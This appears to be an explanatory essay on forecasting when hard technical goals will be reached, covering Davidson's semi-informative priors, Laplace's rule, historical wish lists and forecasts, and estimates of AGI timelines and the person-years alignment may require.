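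But firms often fail for commercial reasons, and one that closes after three years adds little to the total. Davidson also argues that researchers tend to drop hopeless goals, so decades of continued work on a goal are some evidence that it can be reached. This is reasonable, although fusion researchers have kept going for 75 years and most experts have thought fusion power possible throughout.

His other three classes put limits on the estimate or check it:

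| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 to 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

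One upper limit on the chance of AGI comes from the history of technologies that transformed society. It assumes that there have been two such transformations, and that the chance of another in any year depends on how much technological progress people make that year. AGI would be only one possible transformation, so it should be less likely than a transformation of any kind.

Davidson uses the number of transformative technologies under development to limit the estimate and rule out absurd results. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten such technologies in 2020 and expects them to finish fewer than 0.5 in ten years. If the method gave each technology a high chance of success, it would predict far more than that. The check is somewhat circular, since the 0.5 is itself a forecast.

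The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. The list for the class he finds most relevant includes successes but no failures. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, though he thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### What if the class includes immortality?

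Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", which appears in a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of his report. The examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the Moon flight has clearly happened. If people had each of these six ambitions for 2,000 years, that is one success in a combined total of about 12,000 years.

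Another suggestion was to count the years between an idea and its realization, which for flight would mean from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Starting the count for flight in 400 BC would change the five-case rate from one success per 135 years to about one per 870 years. Davidson didn't work out what either reference class would imply.

However, a year in which a few people only dreamed of flying is hardly a failed attempt, and Davidson counts only years of sustained research. He also tried weighting each year by how much technology advanced in it, which reduces the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 to about 139 years of trying. Ancient ambitions are therefore weak evidence about how long a modern research field will take to reach its goal. They are better evidence that some attractive goals stay out of reach or are impossible.

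A longer list doesn't give a fairer mixture of successes and failures if its author already knew the outcomes, which is also the problem with the five cases. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces a list by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke of inventions that people had long expected. It includes flying machines, submarines and telephones along with immortality, teleportation and telepathy. But Clarke wrote in the twentieth century, when he already knew that people had built many of these things. A forecaster needs lists that people wrote before they knew the outcomes.

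### Robert Boyle's wish list

The chemist Robert Boyle wrote such a list in the 1660s. It has 24 items, according to the Royal Society's *Robert Boyle's astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010). They include the art of flying, staying underwater for a long time, finding one's position accurately, a ship that cannot sink, and varnishes that give off perfume when rubbed.

Verdicts on Boyle's list are informal and depend on how generously one reads it. *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle*, a blog post, finds that people have achieved almost everything on the list "in some fashion". It counts "the prolongation of life" as a success because life expectancy has risen from about 35 years in seventeenth-century England to a world average of 71.5 in 2014. It adds that the earlier figure was low mainly because so many children died. A commenter on Boing Boing's *Robert Boyle's 17th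 century wishlist for future scientific breakthroughs* answered "not really?" for the same item, because nobody has stopped aging.

Boyle's wording often allows both readings. In the list posted by the Royal Society (2010), he asked for the recovery of youth "or at least some of the Marks of it", such as new teeth and hair colored as in youth. Dentures and hair dye might satisfy that wording without making anyone younger. The society's announcement describes the cure of diseases "by transplantation" as a prediction of organ transplants, which is a generous reading because Boyle wrote the phrase three centuries before surgeons could perform them.

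The reading makes a large difference to the rate. With a constant yearly chance of success λ, the share of goals reached after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), so:

**Years per success = t / −ln(share still open)**

Boyle set his 24 goals about 360 years ago. The rate is one success per 145 years if a generous judge counts 22 of them as achieved, and one per 519 years if a strict judge counts 12.

The date of Boyle's list is also a poor start date for many of its goals. According to Ferlier (2018), he copied much of the list from Francis Bacon, who died in 1626, so many of the goals are at least a few decades older than the list. A list written in advance can also still be subject to selection effects. The Royal Society displayed this one as a set of extraordinary predictions, although Boyle wrote it as a list of hopes. A seventeenth-century wish list on which nothing had come true would probably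 have stayed in the archive. Nautilus' *Has Science Realized This 350-Year-Old Alchemist Wish List?* (2015) checks only eight of the 24 items, which narrows the sample further.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

A better test comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It was influential long before anyone could check the list, so its fame doesn't depend on its accuracy.

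Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reviewed the list after the deadline, and Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) describes the method. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

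Averaging the judges' scores hides disagreement about whether a forecast came true. If four judges give a forecast 1 and four give it 3, the average is 2 and the forecast passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If five give it 2 and three give it 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thinks it has happened. The judges disagreed considerably about how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most on clear forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

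A 45% success rate over 33 years corresponds to one success per 55 years. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher rate. They wrote that, for each innovation, one could find a responsible expert who would call it very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. If they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would happen, they expected one success per 11 to 14 years.

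Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, that they agreed only that each innovation was likely. He rejects it because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds implying chances of up to 83%, so the first 100 should have been likelier than that. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but notes that nobody asked other experts at the time, so it's hard to say whether anyone would have done better.

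Even one success per 55 years is probably too optimistic for goals like fusion power, because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely, and many of these built on existing technologies such as lasers and computers. Not every miss is evidence of technical difficulty. The lowest-rated forecasts included human hibernation, which remains out of reach, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, which people may not want.

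Some fields had more hits than others. Three of the four highest-rated forecasts concerned computers and communications: cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasting. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, especially where falling costs let more people experiment and contribute. A forecaster who did that in 1967 would have had a reason to bet on business computers over hibernation, though the overall hit rate for the list would have given both the same chance.

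## How should estimates based on past effort be changed?

A base rate gives the chance of reaching a typical goal, but a forecaster usually also knows how long people have already tried. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives a rule for lowering the starting estimate as failures accumulate. He divides past work into trials, such as years, and supposes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. After n failed trials:

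**Chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)**

Here 1/N is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success the forecaster gave the first trial. The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, because the starting estimate counts as much as v successes in v × N earlier trials.

If the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 per year, a century of failure lowers the chance for the next year to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates. When v is 0.1, 50 years of failure lower the chance to 1 in 600. Davidson finds that drop much too large, since a goal with a steady 1% chance per year has about a 60% chance of still being unmet after 50 years. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

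The rule is another form of the Lomax hazard, a/(b+z), with N equal to b/a and v equal to a.

### Why Laplace's rule starts too high

Laplace's rule of succession sets N to 2 and v to 1. If each year since 1956 counts as a trial, the rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

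This early optimism carries over into later forecasts. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the next year and a 20% chance in the next 16 years. Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives chances of 1 in 364 and 4% over the same periods. The failures reduce Laplace's yearly estimate 33-fold but Davidson's by less than a fifth. A very low forecast therefore comes mainly from an initial belief that the goal was hard, and only slightly from the failures.

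Davidson's rule still gives the first year the highest chance of success, which is unrealistic for a project with several steps. This matters little for an old goal, because the estimates from his simulated ten-step sequence were within a factor of two of the simple rule's after about 50 years, when people might have completed all but one step.

### The simple rule applied to four past goals

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove the dependence on trial length by treating time as continuous. After T years without success, the chance of no success in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), so:

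**Chance of success in the next t years = t / (T + t)**

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. For any other exponent a, the chance is 1 − (T/(T+t))^a. The table shows both versions applied to calendar time, along with Davidson's rule at N = 300 and v = 1.

| Goal, and start of the count | Forecast period | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.3 | Davidson's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
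| Powered flight, 1799 | 1899–1903 | 4% | 1% | 1% | Reached |
| Protein structure prediction, 1972 | 2016–2020 | 8% | 3% | 1% | Reached |
| Four-color theorem, 1852 | 1972–1976 | 3% | 1% | 1% | Reached |
| Fusion power, 1951 | 1976–2026 | 67% | 28% | 13% | Open |

The table illustrates the rule but doesn't test it, because its dates come from hindsight. The periods for the three successes end in the year people reached the goal, and fusion is on the list because it is still open. A 4% forecast also isn't wrong just because the event happened. To test the method, Davidson suggests listing what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking how well it would have done.

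The table shows the limits of a rule that distinguishes goals only by elapsed time. With an exponent of 1, the rule would have given flight a 6% chance in the next four years in 1860, when engines were far too heavy, and a lower chance in 1899. For the same reason, lowering the exponent improves the fusion forecast but worsens the other three. Fusion research was only 25 years old in 1976, so the rule gave it the best prospects. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic in this situation, when people have not been trying for long and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

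### Allow for goals that nobody can reach

All these versions assume that the goal is possible. Let q be the initial probability that it isn't, and S the chance that a possible goal would still be open by now. Then:

**Probability that the goal is impossible, given failure so far = q / (q + (1 − q) × S)**

Davidson tried an initial probability of 20% that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, there is an 82% chance of seeing 64 years of failure even if AGI is possible, so the probability of impossibility rises only to 23%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2%, when impossibility is left out, to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10, the chance of 64 years of failure is only 12% if AGI is possible, so the probability of impossibility rises to 67% and the forecast falls from 18% to 5.9%. That is lower than the 7.9% he gets from a first-trial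 probability of 1 in 50, because a long failure is strong evidence of impossibility if the goal should have been easy.

The adjustment matters most when nobody has seen anything like the goal in nature. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and proteins fold by themselves. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, but not that a power station can sell fusion electricity at a competitive price. The forecaster should therefore ask whether the exact goal is possible. For example, the four-color theorem has a proof, but it may not have one short enough for a person to check unaided.

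### Use a metric only where people know the threshold

If a metric has been rising steadily and people know what value it has to reach, extrapolation is better than any prior based on effort. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip. Protein researchers also had a known target, a score of about 90. The map-size record for the four-color theorem had no such target. Fusion's triple product has a known threshold for ignition but no known threshold for competitive electricity.

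Knowing the threshold is not enough if the trend is unreliable, as extrapolations of the triple product would have shown.

When a metric is far below its threshold, forecasters can rule out success in the next few years, even if they can't predict when success will come. Cotton-Barratt argues that ruling out early success matters much less for funding decisions than for forecasting. Money spent today can hasten a success that is ten years away.

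When people know an amount of effort that would almost certainly be enough, a log-uniform prior works better than Davidson's rule, which always leaves some probability for enormous difficulties. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a goal needs at least 10²⁰ computer operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. Davidson's rule with v = 1 can fit both beliefs only by putting more than half the probability below 10²³. A log-uniform prior that spreads the 90% evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range has its median at about 10³¹.

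### Give weight to tools from other fields

If a goal depended on a missing tool, the forecaster can restart the count of failed trials when the tool arrives. Under Davidson's rule, restarting matters less when the first-trial probability is low, because a forecaster who always expected a long wait learned little from the early failures. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 50, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19%. At 1 in 300 the estimate rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, and at 1 in 1,000 it stays at 1.5%.

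Under the rule with exponent 1, restarting makes a large difference:

| Goal | Original start | Later start | Forecast with the later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight by 1903 | 4% | 1891, Lilienthal's glides | 33% |
| Protein structure prediction by 2020 | 8% | 2011, modern co-evolution methods | 44% |
| Four-color theorem by 1976 | 3% | 1965, computer tests of configurations | 36% |
| Fusion power by 2026 | 67% | 1969, the T-3 tokamak | 88% |

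Later starts improve the forecasts for the three goals that people reached, but make the fusion forecast worse. In 1976 the tokamak would have seemed as good a reason to restart as the others, since several countries were building tokamaks and the results were improving quickly. Tokamaks brought a scientific gain above 1 much closer, but helped far less with the materials, tritium and cost problems. A restart is therefore justified only for the part of the goal that the tool helps with.

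### Split bundled goals

Splitting a goal makes sense when its parts can be finished separately. If each part is valuable on its own, as with cures for different cancers, the forecaster can estimate the share of parts solved. Cotton-Barratt expects this share to grow roughly with the logarithm of effort. If the goal needs every part, as a fusion power station does, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of completing them all.

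Davidson gives an example of a goal with independent parts, applying Laplace's rule to each part after 64 years of failure. The chance of finishing within 16 years is 20% with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Over 100 years the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%, a smaller relative difference.

Independence is a strong assumption. The estimate would still be 0.8% if people had already finished 997 of 1,000 parts, although most forecasters would take that progress as a sign that the last three could be done. Success on different parts also often has a shared cause. For example, cheap, powerful magnets might help a fusion company with both energy gain and cost.

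Knowing only that a goal has many parts does not necessarily lower the forecast. When Davidson keeps the chance of success in the first century fixed and doesn't assume how many parts remain, his 4.2% forecast for AGI rises to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100. The forecast drops sharply only when the forecaster knows that several parts are still unsolved.

### A worked mixture of effort and waiting

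A forecaster usually doesn't know whether a goal requires a tool that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the chances are even. If it doesn't require one, its difficulty follows the log-uniform prior between $1 million and $10 billion. If it does, no amount of spending will achieve the goal until the tool arrives, and the difficulty then follows the same prior, counting only money spent from that point.

Under the log-uniform half of the estimate, spending $1 billion had a 75% chance of success and a 25% chance of failure. Under the waiting half, it was certain to fail. After the failure, the weights are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the probability that the goal is waiting for a tool is 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%.

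| Situation | Probability that the goal needed the tool | Chance that the next $100 million succeeds | Same chance under the log-uniform prior alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money spent, no tool | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| $100 million spent, no tool | 67% | 5% | 15% |
| $1 billion spent, no tool | 80% | 0.8% | 4% |
| The tool has just arrived | 80% | 41% | 4% |
| Another $100 million fails with the tool | 68% | 11% | 4% |

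The tool's arrival raises the estimate about fiftyfold, from 0.8% to 41%, although nobody has made progress on the goal itself. The 41% is the 80% chance that the goal needed the tool, multiplied by a 50% chance that the next $100 million is then enough to reach it, plus a small contribution from the chance that the goal did not need the tool. Someone using only the log-uniform prior would overestimate the chance of success before the tool arrived and would not raise the estimate afterward.

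The estimates without a tool assume that none appears during the next $100 million of spending. After $1 billion of failure, even a 10% chance that the tool arrives just before that spending begins raises the estimate from 0.8% to about 5%. Most of the forecast then depends on when the tool arrives, so the forecaster should devote most of the work to that question.

The estimate can jump even if the forecaster initially thinks the goal probably doesn't need a missing tool. If the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that it does, the estimate after $1 billion is 3% before the tool arrives and 18% afterwards. The jump depends more on recognizing the right tool. If there is an even chance that the new invention is the missing tool, the 41% estimate falls to 21%.

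The example also assumes that failure without the tool is no evidence of how hard the goal will be with it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models the opposite case, in which one unknown difficulty affects every approach. A failure may then mean that the approach was wrong or that the whole problem is hard, so it also lowers the estimated chance that untried approaches will work. If a new tool leaves much of the old difficulty in place, the estimate should rise by less than it does in the example.

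### Do these priors throw away the best evidence?

Davidson says one weakness of his method is that it excludes evidence of how close people are to a goal and how fast they are approaching it. For many goals, that is the most useful evidence available. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* raised a related doubt by asking how Cotton-Barratt's model improves on judging that one problem "seems on average easier" than another.

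Davidson replies that the prior is a starting point. Someone who begins at 5% can ask whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower probability. He accepts that the exercise is useless when direct evidence is reliable, as when a phone company has already announced a release date.

This is a good defense for a goal like powered flight in 1899, when most people had no trusted measure of progress and no way to tell Langley's prospects from the Wrights'. It is weaker for protein structure prediction in 2018, when anyone could look up the contest scores. Forecasters should also avoid counting the same failures twice. If experts are pessimistic because people have failed for decades, their pessimism adds little to a prior that already includes those failures.

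Effort-based priors also suggest that most problems differ less in *tractability*, the chance that the next doubling of effort will solve them, than people suppose. If 10% is typical, a problem ten times as tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and people rarely leave such an opportunity unused. For a problem a tenth as tractable, even ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort so far, would have less than a 10% chance of success. Most problems that have a solution probably aren't that hard, so their tractability should fall within about a hundredfold range.

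The estimates for mathematical conjectures, from 10% to about 50% per doubling, fall well within that range. But the argument assumes that each doubling is about equally promising, which is the point in dispute. It doesn't apply to teleportation, which nobody knows how to begin, or to a goal that can't be reached until a new tool exists. It also gives the chance of success per doubling of effort, not per dollar. Doubling the effort on a neglected problem may cost $1 million, while doubling it on fusion would cost many billions.

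Because of the same diminishing returns, extra work is worth more if a solution turns out to be needed early rather than late. Future of Humanity Institute (2015) points out that people will have done less work by the early date. If they would have spent $10 million by then and $100 million by the late date, an extra dollar adds about ten times as much to the chance of success in the early case.

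### How forecasters have used these priors for AI

Davidson's central estimate for the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 was 8%, and the settings he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The result depends on what counts as a trial. His central estimate was 4% when each trial was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. The last two figures are higher because he expected both quantities to grow quickly.

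Davidson made these estimates using data up to 2020. When he also assumed that nobody would build AGI by the end of 2025, the central estimate fell from 8% to 4.6%, because fewer years were left and there were more failures to count. But the progress of AI systems was a good reason to raise the estimate, since they went from writing passable text to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Davidson's figures show what past effort alone implies, but they are now a poor forecast.

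People have also asked how much work AI alignment needs, meaning the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 forum post, puts rough numbers on it, most of them estimated with the help of AI models:

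| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, to about 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

P versus NP is further along the scale than Apollo, although people have put only about a thousandth as much work into it. The post concludes that beyond Apollo the scale measures the need for a new kind of idea, which more people and money can't easily supply. Olah's scale therefore combines the amount of work with the need for a new idea, the two kinds of difficulty that a forecaster most needs to separate.

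If alignment is a matter of accumulated work, the log-uniform rule gives a rough answer. Going from 10,000 person-years to Apollo's 3.5 million takes about eight and a half doublings. If each doubling has a 10% chance of success, there is a 59% chance that this would be enough. The post's author is more hopeful and guesses that the work is already 10–20% done, but researchers don't agree on what finished alignment would look like, so it is unclear what would count as 100%. Those who think alignment needs a new idea regard most of the work so far as exploration at best, and would start the count close to zero.
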